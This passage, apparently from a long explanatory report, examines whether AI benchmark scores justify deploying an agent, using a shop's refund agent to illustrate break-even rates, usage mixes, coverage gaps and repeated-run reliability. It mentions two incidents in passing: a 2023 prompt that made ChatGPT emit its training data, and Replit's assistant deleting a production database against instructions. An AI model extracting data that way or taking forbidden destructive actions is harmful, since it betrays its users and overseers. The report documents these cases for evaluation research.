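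A buyer who takes a high score on BBQ, a test of social bias, as evidence of fairness might be looking at evidence of reasoning ability instead. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on the reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests, yet BBQ is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases.

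Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't adjust for general ability, which could raise scores on many tests at once and make distinct skills look alike. Their method can still detect differences, since tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and tests of whether they refuse harmless ones gave nearly opposite rankings, as they should. Overlap between benchmarks matters most if the shop takes a "policy-following" score to measure policy-following in particular.

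### The break-even success rate

Suppose the first three claims hold, so that the agent's score is its true success rate in the shop. Whether to use it still depends on money. Say that each refund the agent handles correctly saves the shop €1 of staff time, and each one it gets wrong costs €20. With a success rate $p$, the average gain per request is

$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times 20 = 21p - 20,$$

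which is positive only when $p$ is above 20/21, or about 95.2%. In general, if a success is worth $B$ and a failure costs $C$, the break-even rate is $C/(B+C)$.

The shop gains €160 a week on its thousand requests at 96%, but loses €260 at 94%. A score that is two points too high can therefore reverse the choice. Two points is a small bias compared with the drop in the ImageNet experiment, where retesting with new photographs lowered accuracy by at least 11 points.

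At these prices, the vendor's score of 90% is enough to decide that the shop shouldn't let the agent issue refunds alone. The score's confidence interval, about 87.4% to 92.6%, is entirely below the break-even rate of 95.2%. If a mistake cost only €5, the break-even rate would be 83.3%, below the whole interval, and the same score would support approval. At €12, the break-even rate would be 92.3%, which is inside the interval, so the score wouldn't settle the decision.

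An agent that gets 480 of 500 items correct scores 96%, but its interval runs from 94.3% to 97.7% and includes the €20 break-even rate. Raising the lower end to 95.2% would take about 2,500 items at the same success rate. More items would not correct a bias, such as the benchmark's requests being easier than the shop's. If the shop cared only about its average gain and had no way to learn more, it would still be right to go ahead at 96%, because its best estimate is a profit. But it can usually run a trial first.

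The shop will often know the score more precisely than the cost of a mistake. If it knows only that a mistake costs between €10 and €30, the break-even rate could be anywhere from 90.9% to 96.8%, and a better benchmark won't narrow that range. The formula also assumes that the alternative to the agent is worth nothing. If another arrangement already saves the shop €0.30 per request and a mistake costs €20, the agent's success rate has to beat 20.3/21, or about 96.7%.

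Salaudeen and colleagues warn that even a perfectly measured property can lead to an invalid claim if the pass mark doesn't fit the consequences of a mistake. They advise everyone involved to decide how much risk they will accept before weighing the evidence. This seems sensible for a shop considering a vendor's agent, because once the agent has scored 94.5%, it is easy to find reasons for a 94% pass mark.

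### Errors that cost different amounts

The break-even rate is calculated as if every mistake costs the same. Suppose two agents each make 50 errors in 1,000 requests, so both have a success rate of 95%. All of Agent X's errors cost €1, perhaps a slightly wrong postage deduction, for a total of €50. Agent Y makes 45 errors of that kind and five that cost €200 each, such as refunding a stranger's order, for a total of €1,045. If each success is still worth €1, X gains the shop €900 and Y loses it €95.

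To tell them apart, the shop needs to know what the errors were. A benchmark could list every error with its type and amount, and each buyer could then apply its own costs. But the benchmark can still miss rare, severe errors. If they occur in five of every 1,000 requests, a random sample of 500 will contain none about 8% of the time.

A weather model's benchmark score can leave out how much harm its errors could cause. GraphCast, a neural network, was the first machine-learning model to beat a leading physical forecasting system on several key measures in WeatherBench, a benchmark for global forecasts. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the standard scores can't show whether it is ready for high-stakes use. The default measures often penalise mistakes about storms and other rare events too lightly, and models such as GraphCast hedge their longer-range forecasts by blurring them. Energy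 companies also need estimates of uncertainty, which GraphCast doesn't provide. But WeatherBench lets users write their own measures. An electricity planner could penalise overestimates of sunshine more heavily than underestimates, because an overestimate can leave the grid short of power.

### When the same evidence calls for different actions

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, turn this problem into a test. Let $E$ be the evidence that a benchmark records about a case and $D$ the action that the case requires. The evidence determines the action only if

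$$D = f(E)$$

for some rule $f$, which means that cases with the same evidence must always require the same action. Agents X and Y break this condition. The evidence for both is "95%", but the shop should approve one and reject the other, and no rule that sees only "95%" can get both right. Nor can further calculation on the same number help. Any statistic computed from $E$ is the same for X and Y, because $E$ is. The shop needs new information, such as the number of severe errors.

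Mansouri and Arai looked for violations in public scientific data. Tox21 is a collection of toxicity tests on chemical compounds. They used the results of seven tests as the evidence and a separate test, SR-p53, as the result that decides the action. They then grouped the compounds that had identical results on all seven. The groups were 97.9% mixed, meaning that they contained compounds with different SR-p53 results. (Their formula gives larger groups more weight.)

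Another test used JARVIS, a database of materials. The decision was whether a material's band gap, an electronic property, was above a threshold. The evidence was a model's prediction of the material's formation energy, a measure of its stability. A rule that gave each material the most common answer among materials with similar predictions was wrong 20.3% of the time. A procedure that decided only the clear cases and measured the band gap in the rest reduced false decisions to 0.128%.

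The reduction is less remarkable than it sounds because the procedure looked up the answer in nearly every case. It decided only 2.46% of the materials from the existing evidence and looked up the missing property for the other 97.5%. In Tox21, where false decisions fell from 1.19% to 0.027%, it looked up more than 99%. The more useful result is the break-even cost of checking. In JARVIS, measuring the band gap was worthwhile if it cost less than 20.7% of what a false decision cost. In Tox21, the limit was 1.18% because there were fewer mistakes to prevent.

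The choice of extra measurement also mattered. In a smaller experiment on 187 materials, adding a second calculation of the band gap let the procedure decide 72.0% of cases, with false decisions in 0.54%. Adding a noisy copy of the formation energy let it decide only 15.1%, with false decisions in 3.69%. This difference is unsurprising because the second band-gap calculation had a 0.98 correlation with the answer. Still, a shop could make the same mistake of adding an unhelpful measurement if it asked a vendor for 500 more routine test items when it needed information about expensive refunds.

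None of these are tests of language models. Mansouri and Arai had hundreds or thousands of compounds and materials with known answers. A shop chooses among a few dozen agents at most and seldom knows how any of them performed elsewhere, so it can't sort them by score and check whether each group is mixed. The logical condition applies to any benchmark, but the percentages don't show how often AI benchmarks violate it.

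### How much uncertainty a decision can tolerate

Requiring $D = f(E)$ to hold exactly is too strict for most decisions, because a single exception among a thousand compounds makes the whole group mixed. The result also depends on the size of the groups. In JARVIS, groups of about 280 materials were never unanimous, while 27% of groups of ten were. Yet with the smaller groups, the error rate of the best simple rule fell only from 19.3% to 17.7%. How often the evidence leads to a wrong decision, and how serious the consequences are, matter more than how many groups are mixed.

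By that standard, the seven Tox21 tests may be good enough. A rule based on them alone was wrong for 1.19% of compounds. If a wrong decision does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good, the user can tolerate errors in up to 4.8% of cases. If it does 100 times as much, the limit is 0.99%, and the rule's error rate is too high.

A low error rate doesn't prove that the evidence is informative. The best rule based on the seven tests made 85% as many errors as a rule that gave every compound the more common answer. Most of the apparent accuracy came from one answer being rare. If the rare answer signals danger, the remaining errors will mostly be missed dangers, which are probably the more harmful kind. Likewise, in a shop where 99% of refund requests are valid, an agent that approved every request would be 99% accurate but would pay every fraudulent claim.

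Mansouri and Arai give a version of their condition that allows for error. An action $a$ is acceptable if, for every case $s$ that fits the evidence,

$$L(a,s) - \min_{a'} L(a',s) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $L$ is the loss from taking an action in that case and $\varepsilon$ is the largest avoidable loss the user will accept. Suppose the shop knows that an agent is either X or Y but can't tell which. If it approves the agent, the worst outcome is Y's loss of €95 per 1,000 requests. If it rejects the agent, it may give up X's gain of €900. A shop that can bear a €95 loss can approve the agent even though the evidence doesn't determine the right action. If Y's five severe errors cost €2,000 each instead of €200, approval could lose €9,095, and rejection becomes the safer choice.

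This version uses only the worst case. They also give one based on average losses, which suits a shop that handles many small refunds and can absorb a bad week. The worst case deserves more weight where a mistake is hard to reverse or affects people who had no part in the decision. Cook and Hatala similarly ask for more and better evidence when a wrong decision would do more harm.

Further evidence is worth getting if it saves more than it costs. With the original costs of €1 and €20, a wrong refund leaves the shop €21 worse off than a right one. At a success rate of 96%, a staff check that caught every mistake would therefore be worth up to €0.84 per refund (4% of €21). A one-off trial can be better value. If X and Y are equally likely, a trial that identified the agent would have a 50% chance of sparing the shop a weekly loss of €95, which is an average saving of €47.50 a week. A €200 trial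 would pay for itself in just over four weeks.

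## How much of the intended use does a benchmark cover?

The break-even calculations used the agent's benchmark score as its success rate in the shop. The two can differ even if the grading is perfect and the agent behaves as it did in the test, because the shop may receive a different mix of requests.

### The operational profile

Software engineers worked on this problem long before language models. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define a program's operational profile as the inputs it receives in use and how often each occurs. Musa (1999) gives part of the profile of a telephone service, in which 18% of operations were answered voice calls to people without pagers, 17% were unanswered calls to such people, and 15% were faxes. If testers draw cases at random in these proportions, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate customers later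 experience.

Frequencies matter because some faults almost never cause failures. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

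For the refund agent, the operational profile is the share of requests that belongs to each type. If $p_k$ is the share of type $k$ and $s_k$ is the agent's success rate on it, the overall success rate is

$$S = \sum_k p_k s_k.$$

Suppose the vendor reports a new score of 463 out of 500 and breaks it down by type of request. Simple requests involve one item and no complications. Exceptional requests depend on an exception in the policy, such as a rule for opened goods. Multi-step requests combine several actions, such as a return, an exchange and a partial refund.

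| Type of request | Success rate | Share of benchmark | Share of shop's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 98% | 70% | 40% |
| Exceptional | 90% | 20% | 30% |
| Multi-step | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Overall success rate | | 92.6% | 84.2% |

The agent's accuracy on each type of request is the same in the shop as on the benchmark, but the mix of requests differs. It would therefore get 158 of the shop's thousand weekly requests wrong, rather than the 74 expected from the benchmark's mix. At €12 per mistake, the agent must get 92.3% of requests right to break even. The shop would expect to gain about €38 a week but would lose about €1,054.

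Differences this large also occur with real models. Zhao cites *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's questions were like the first set and 20% were like the second, the expected success rate would be about 84%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 62%.

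### What reweighting needs

The shop needs a success rate for each type to do this calculation, but many benchmarks report only an average. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends that publishers add scores weighted for a few typical deployments. According to the paper, giving every scenario equal weight, as some summaries of the broad test suite HELM do, rarely matches how anyone uses a model.

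The benchmark may also have the fewest items where the shop needs the most. The 60% score for multi-step requests comes from only 50 items. This has little effect on the benchmark's own average, where those requests count for a tenth, but they count for three tenths of the shop's. The margin of error is about 2 points on the benchmark's 92.6% and about 4.5 points on the shop's 84.2%. If the vendor had divided the 500 items in the shop's proportions, the margin on the shop's figure would have been about 3 points. Testers can also deliberately include extra items of a difficult type and correct for this afterwards by weighting the results, a method called importance sampling. Zhao notes that it allows the same tests to find faults and estimate reliability.

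The shop also has to estimate its own profile. If staff sort 50 past requests and find 15 multi-step ones, the true share could plausibly be from about 19% to 44%. The agent's overall success rate would be 88% at the low end of that range and 79% at the high end, provided the other two types keep the same proportion to each other. Sorting a full week's thousand requests would narrow the range to about 27% to 33%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) calculates with a range of possible profiles because a short usage log rarely justifies choosing just one.

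Requests of the same type can also differ in difficulty. If the shop's multi-step requests are harder than the benchmark's, 60% is too high, and changing the weights won't correct it. When Recht and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test, for example, accuracy fell even though the mix of categories was the same. *More Agents, More Reliable?* therefore tells assessors to choose types within which the cases are about equally hard. This is good advice, but the shop can't be sure it has done this until it has tried the agent on some of its own requests.

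### Requests that match no tested type

Now suppose that 5% of the shop's requests belong to none of the three types. Perhaps they concern gift cards, or orders that two people paid for together. The other 95% keep the same mix as before. The benchmark contains no evidence about the remaining 5%, so the agent might fail all of them or get them all right. Its overall success rate is therefore between

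$$0.95 \times 84.2\% \approx 80\% \quad \text{and} \quad 0.95 \times 84.2\% + 5\% \approx 85\%.$$

Adding more items of the types already tested can't narrow this range. If a mistake costs €5, the break-even rate is 83.3%, so whether the agent makes or loses money depends on the untested requests. The shop could write items for the missing types. It could also tell the agent to pass unfamiliar requests to staff, but then it would have to test whether the agent recognises them.

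To calculate the range, we have to know that the untested share is 5%. A log of past requests can supply that figure for gift cards, but it won't include anything customers never asked human staff. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, gives an example from 2023, when researchers told ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever and it produced several megabytes of its training data. A benchmark designer would have had no obvious reason to include that request.

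### Can a benchmark cover a general ability?

A refund agent has a fairly narrow job, but developers often present benchmarks as tests of much broader abilities, such as language understanding. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* argues that no finite set of items can cover these abilities. Its title comes from a 1974 children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. The museum has rooms for carrots and for things you find on a wall, but the door labelled "Everything Else" leads outside.

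Raji and colleagues argue that the contents of general benchmarks are arbitrary. GLUE, a well-known test of language understanding, began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues. Its designers cut these to eight or nine tasks, partly for practical reasons such as licensing, awkward formats and whether models still had room to improve. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States, about 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Raji and colleagues don't think adding more items would solve the problem.

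A finite test can still be representative. A poll of a thousand voters can describe a whole country because the pollster knows which population to sample. The stronger part of the argument is that nobody has defined the population of all language-understanding tasks, so benchmark designers can't sample from it or weight tasks by how common they are. A score of 92% on language understanding in general therefore has no clear meaning. The argument is weaker against rankings. If scores on apparently unrelated benchmarks rise and fall together, as Epoch AI reports, a model that leads on many of them will probably do well on the next one too.

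A narrowly stated scope is easier to cover, and Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks for "concrete, well-scoped and contextualized tasks". For broader abilities, they suggest other methods, such as audits and close analysis of errors. The shop might limit its scope to refunds under €50 on unopened goods, requested in English by chat. It could then list the policy rules that apply, sample last year's requests, and count how many fall outside the limits. It still couldn't test every possible message, but it would know what share of its real requests the items represent. But a shop with different rules would need a different benchmark.

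Existing benchmarks are far from covering work in general. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used a language model to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to a US government catalogue of occupations. The benchmarks contained 72,342 tasks and together covered 56.5% of the catalogue's work domains. Most tasks were in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Only 1.4% of the sampled examples involved management and 0.3% legal work, although much of both is done on computers. The researchers attribute this imbalance to convenience, because programming tasks are easy to state and their results easy to check.

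Adding tasks often does little to increase coverage. WebShop, a simulated shopping site, has 12,251 tasks and covers 8.7% of the domains, while GDPval has 220 tasks and covers 47.8%. Even the higher figure overstates coverage, since a domain counts as covered if one task matches it, whether or not the benchmark tests that domain well.

Some benchmarks are designed to cover a broad range of work. *OccuBench* (2026), for example, has scenarios from 100 professional roles in 65 specialised domains. However, its designers removed tasks that the tested agents always solved, and for each remaining task they kept the difficulty level with the lowest success rate. The scores therefore don't estimate how often an agent would succeed at typical work in those roles.

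### Similar questions are not the same as actual use

NIST's generalized accuracy, which extends to similar questions outside the benchmark, deals with part of the coverage problem. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, estimate it with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields that few AI evaluators use. In its simplest form, the model is

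$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a_m + b_i,$$

where $P$ is the chance that AI model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly, $a_m$ is the AI model's ability and $b_i$ is how easy the question is. The method treats the $b_i$ as random draws from a normal distribution and uses the test results to estimate how spread out it is. Evaluators can then average over the whole distribution, including questions that nobody has written. For example, an AI model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance on a question of average difficulty. If the standard deviation of $b_i$ is also 2, its generalized accuracy is only about 78%, because it loses more on the hard questions than it gains on the easy ones.

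Keller and colleagues tried this method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It gave narrower confidence intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but it requires more assumptions about the data. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions, and the checks can also reveal faults in a benchmark.

The method also distinguishes error patterns that can produce the same average score. The models scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, their results were more consistent when they answered the same question again, but varied more from one question to the next. If an agent's refund errors followed that pattern, staff could identify the requests it usually gets wrong and handle those themselves. This would be harder if the errors were scattered, as they were on the logic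 questions.

However, in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for language models, or that the labels may be wrong. A shop that wants to reweight scores could have the same trouble, because a request that its staff sort as simple may not be simple for the agent.

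Generalized accuracy still depends on what "similar" means. A population of questions similar to the vendor's 500 would have the same mix, with 70% simple requests. In the example, even a perfect estimate for that population would be 92.6%, while the agent's success rate in the shop would be 84.2%. To account for the shop's mix, the evaluator has to add the operational profile.

### How many different things a suite measures

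A buyer might hope to get better coverage by looking at several benchmarks, but they often provide much the same information. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measure this overlap. They collect the results of many models, subtract the average result on each task, and use a standard decomposition to split the remaining differences between models into separate patterns. If pattern $i$ accounts for a share $\lambda_i$ of the variation, the effective number of signals is

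$$ED = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

This number equals 1 when one pattern explains everything and 6 when six patterns are equally important. Three patterns with shares of 75%, 15% and 10% give about 1.7.

The six benchmarks in the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard provide only about 1.7 separate signals across 4,576 models. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, and removing MMLU-Pro changes the result by less than 0.02. Subject labels don't reliably show which tests overlap. Sha and Zhao found that the 20 categories in a benchmark for calling software tools form only seven groups, and that simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript tested much the same skill.

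A ranking based on the average of six such scores partly depends on how much weight each gets. When the researchers chose the weights at random, the model that led under equal weights lost first place in 38% of trials. That model ranked 441st on MATH, the mathematics benchmark, so a buyer who needs an agent for calculations would do better to look at the MATH results.

Sha and Zhao present the measure as a quick check for overlap, not an exact count of abilities. It tends to be too high on data that record only passes and failures, and it depends on which models are included. For example, the correlation between scores on MATH and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, was −0.64 among 188 mostly well-known models but about +0.5 among all 4,576, largely because the full set had a different mix of model sizes.

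The measure also captures differences between models, not score levels. Suppose every agent that does better on simple refunds also does better on multi-step ones. The two sets would provide only one signal, because the calculation removes the average difficulty of each task. Yet an agent could get 98% on one set and 60% on the other. A shop that only wants to rank vendors could drop one set to save money, but it should keep both if it needs to know how many refunds will go wrong.

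### What fixed items leave out

Even a benchmark with items in the right proportions tests an agent in only one set-up. In Zhao's example of a customer-support system, the set-up includes the document search, the filters, the access permissions and the software that routes each request. Suppose a refund benchmark always gives the agent the right page of the policy, but the shop's search tool finds that page only 95% of the time. If the agent fails whenever the page is missing, its success rate on simple requests falls from 98% to about 93%.

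Testers can measure such differences by giving the same items to several versions of a system. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) describes running the same prompts repeatedly while varying the modality and the search conditions. Its statistical model has a separate term for each prompt, which helps separate the effect of the set-up from the difficulty of the prompts. A vendor could run the same items with its test tools and then with the shop's real ones.

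Real customers leave out order numbers, change their minds and attach photographs of the wrong product. Perturbation tests, which reword a request without changing its meaning, reproduce a little of this behaviour. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's ARIA programme adds field tests with people to look for effects that depend on the operating environment.

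Benchmarks can also miss failures in long interactions, where one mistake can lead to another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that each task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones, as benchmark items usually do. They say their method doesn't suit agents whose memory or tool use links one result to the next. For example, a refund agent might wrongly promise a customer a full refund on Monday, then honour the promise on Thursday because it is in the conversation history. A benchmark that tested the two conversations separately could miss the second mistake.

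Failures in use can also share a cause. If somebody uploads an outdated returns policy, the agent may mishandle every request that depends on it until somebody notices. Fixed benchmark items also don't reflect later changes to the shop's data, such as a longer return window before Christmas. An agent that has learned to expect 14 days may do well on the old items and wrongly refuse refunds in December.

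Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 studies of benchmark problems from 2014 to 2024. They found that most benchmarks use text, that safety tests are almost entirely in English, and that evaluators often judge a model's general abilities from a single round of testing. Tests also tend to leave out the people and other AI systems that a model will interact with. One study in the review found that most medical benchmarks didn't meet the needs clinicians described, and that none covered the tasks the clinicians wanted most urgently.

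The review also covers poor documentation, commercial pressure, gaming and the habit of trusting a benchmark because many papers cite it. It concludes that benchmarks can't yet be the only or main source of the assurances that policymakers want. The researchers looked for papers that criticise benchmarks, starting with the one by Raji and colleagues and following citations. The review is therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

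An image model appeared to be very good at detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays. Most of the images of collapsed lungs came from patients who already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors use to treat the condition, and the model had learned to detect the drain. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed those images. A hospital would mainly want such a model for undiagnosed patients, who wouldn't have a drain.

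## Can an average success rate show that a system is reliable?

Suppose a benchmark contains the shop's requests in exactly the right proportions, and two agents each get 90% of them right. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the predictable agent always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. The shop would have to manage the two agents very differently despite their identical averages.

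### Running the same task again

Testers can tell these agents apart by running each task several times. Two measures with confusingly similar names summarise the results. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If a task has success probability $p$ and the runs are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k,$$

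and testers average the result over all tasks.

| | Erratic agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Pass@8 | over 99.99% | 90% |
| Pass^8 | 43% | 90% |

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits work such as programming, where automatic tests can pick out an attempt that works. A shop can't process a customer's refund several times and keep only the correct result, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for customer service.

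Pass^8 measures the chance that an agent gets the same request right in all eight attempts. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes it as the chance that eight customers in a row get good service, but eight customers bring eight different requests. If the requests arrive at random, both agents have a 43% chance of getting all eight right, and both make about 100 mistakes in the shop's thousand weekly requests, though the mistakes are spread differently across those requests.

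The predictable agent is easier to supervise if all its failures are of one recognisable kind, such as gift returns. Staff could then take over about 100 requests a week, but they would have to check all thousand to catch every mistake the erratic agent makes. Repetition can help the erratic agent, though, while the predictable agent would make the same mistake each time. If the erratic agent's runs are independent, the shop could have it work out each refund three times before paying, and use the answer that at least two runs agree on. At least two would be right 97.2% of the time.

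Estimating pass^k takes many runs. If $c$ of $n$ runs of a task succeed, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k \approx \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

*AgentWorld* gives the example of eight successes in ten runs, which yields a pass^8 of 2.2%. Nine successes would have yielded 20%, and ten would have yielded 100%. An agent whose true success rate is 80% has a pass^8 of about 17%. The formula's estimates are correct on average, but ten runs are too few to estimate pass^8 reliably for a single task.

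Real agents fall between the two invented ones. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, now an old model, succeeded on 61% of the τ-bench retail tasks in single runs and had a pass^8 of 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have been much more dependable on some tasks than on others.

Pass^k is still an average over tasks, so it can hide changes in individual ones. Suppose an update enables the predictable agent to handle gift returns but makes it fail on an equal number of exchanges. Its pass^8 would stay at 90%, and the shop's staff would keep watching gift returns instead of exchanges. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore adds statistical tests that compare repeated runs of each task before and after a change.

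### Measuring the four parts of reliability

Repeated runs measure consistency, but Rabanser and colleagues also count robustness, predictability and safety as parts of reliability. Their study uses twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They first published it in February 2026 and revised it for ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

Their main measure of consistency averages $(2s-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $s$ is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The predictable agent would score 1. The erratic agent would score 0.64 with many runs, but would average about 0.71 with only five runs per task, because small samples tend to overstate consistency. (An earlier preprint misstated this calculation, and the ICML version corrects it.) Other measures compare which actions an agent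 takes, their order, and the cost from run to run.

For robustness, they change the test conditions and calculate

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under changed conditions}}{\text{normal accuracy}},\,1\right).$$

An agent that falls from 90% to 81% when customers phrase their requests differently scores 0.9.

To measure predictability, the researchers ask the agent to rate its confidence after each task, and then calculate

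$$P = 1-\text{average of }(c-y)^2,$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence on a task and $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This combines two properties that they also measure separately. Calibration means that tasks with a stated confidence of 80% succeed about 80% of the time. Discrimination means that the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. If the erratic agent reported 90% confidence on every refund, its calibration would be perfect, but its ratings wouldn't help staff decide which refunds to check. It would still score 0.91. An agent that was right 70% of the time and always reported 70% would score 0.79, so the measure partly reflects accuracy.

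The safety score is

$$S = 1-\Pr(\text{violation})\times\text{average severity of violations}.$$

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, which averages the other three parts, because good results elsewhere could hide a rare catastrophe. The safety score, which counts a minor violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1, can also hide a catastrophe. An agent with four minor violations in 100 tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with one severe violation in 100 tasks. A shop should look at the counts for each level of severity, which the researchers also report.

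### What improved in two years

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers tested them on the 26 checked airline tasks from τ-bench and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark in which an assistant searches the web, reads files and reasons through several steps. They ran each task five times. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero for the models that allowed it.

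They also used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They simulated timeouts and other faults in the agents' tools, and changed details such as field names and date formats. They used GPT-4o again to judge from the transcripts whether the agents had broken any rules.

Overall reliability improved only slightly in two years, although accuracy rose steadily. The gain in reliability was moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. The researchers suggest that the airline tasks leave an agent fewer ways to go wrong, because it works with a fixed set of tools in a closed simulation.

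Calibration and safety improved most. Newer models, especially Anthropic's, gave more realistic confidence ratings. Newer models also broke fewer rules. Consistency remained low for all models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

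Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Even on the airline tasks, most models' confidence ratings were no better than chance for choosing which results to trust. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than chance. With most of the other models, a shop that had staff check the refunds the model was least confident about would catch about as many mistakes as by checking refunds at random.

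Most models handled technical faults and changed formats well, but paraphrases still caused problems, mainly on GAIA. The result for faults may be too favourable. The researchers set a 20% chance of a fault on each tool call, but in their published pseudocode the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of calls would leave the agent with an error to handle.

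Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations. They used two benchmarks and only one scaffold for each. An AI judge can make mistakes, and other researchers might choose or weight the measures differently. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The airline results also depend on only 26 tasks, however many times each one is run.

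They argue that their measures could have given warning of real incidents, such as when Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. This is plausible, but they matched the measures to the incidents afterwards and didn't test the systems involved.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that their scores do not measure reliability in the engineering sense, which is the probability that a system works without failure. They say nobody has yet settled what counts as a failure for a general AI agent, what demands it will face, or what conditions it will operate in. A shop whose agent only handles refunds, however, can define a wrong refund, count its requests and list the software the agent uses, so it can try to measure an actual failure rate.

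### Would a more capable agent be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving accuracy is enough to make an agent reliable only if its accuracy becomes perfect or very nearly perfect. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, but they say current agents are far from that level on realistic tasks.

The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. With an average success rate of 90%, pass^8 can be from 43% to 90%. The range narrows to 92% to 99% when the average is 99%, and to 99.2% to 99.9% when it is 99.9%. At that level, the shop would learn little from a separate test of consistency. Rabanser and colleagues expect accuracy to stay well below 100% because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks, but this matters less to a buyer whose refund tasks aren't getting harder.

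High accuracy is a weaker guarantee of the other three parts. An agent could handle 99.9% of neatly worded requests correctly but do much worse on misspelled ones, and its one mistake in a typical week could be very expensive.

### How many flawless trials are enough?

Suppose the shop decides that the agent may refund a stranger's order at most once in 10,000 requests. A test with no such mistakes is encouraging, but how much it proves depends on its length. If each trial has a failure probability $F$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-F)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

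$$F = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an agent passes all 500 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.6%. An agent that failed more often than this would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The result is still compatible with the agent sending six refunds to strangers in a week of a thousand requests.

To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the shop needs

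$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999}\approx 30{,}000$$

trials without a single failure. If one failure occurs, it needs about 47,000 trials in total. The test is also hard on good agents. An agent that fails only once in 20,000 requests is twice as good as the shop requires, but it would have just a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure.

Running 50 tasks ten times each doesn't provide 500 independent trials. If an agent always gets the same result on a given task, the nine extra runs add no information. Passing all 50 tasks then shows only, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails on fewer than about 5.8% of such tasks.

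A benchmark of ordinary size can still support a modest claim about reliability. About 300 flawless trials can show a failure rate below 1%, if the tasks represent the intended use. That may be all a buyer needs if the current process is error-prone. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make this point about robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk because human surgeons also make mistakes.

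Their main subject is software that must almost never fail. They cite a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The requirement is this strict because the risk adds up across a fleet. Over 30 years, 1,000 aircraft with a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what somebody should expect after a period without failures. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, they derive

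$$\Pr(\text{no failure in the next } t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t},$$

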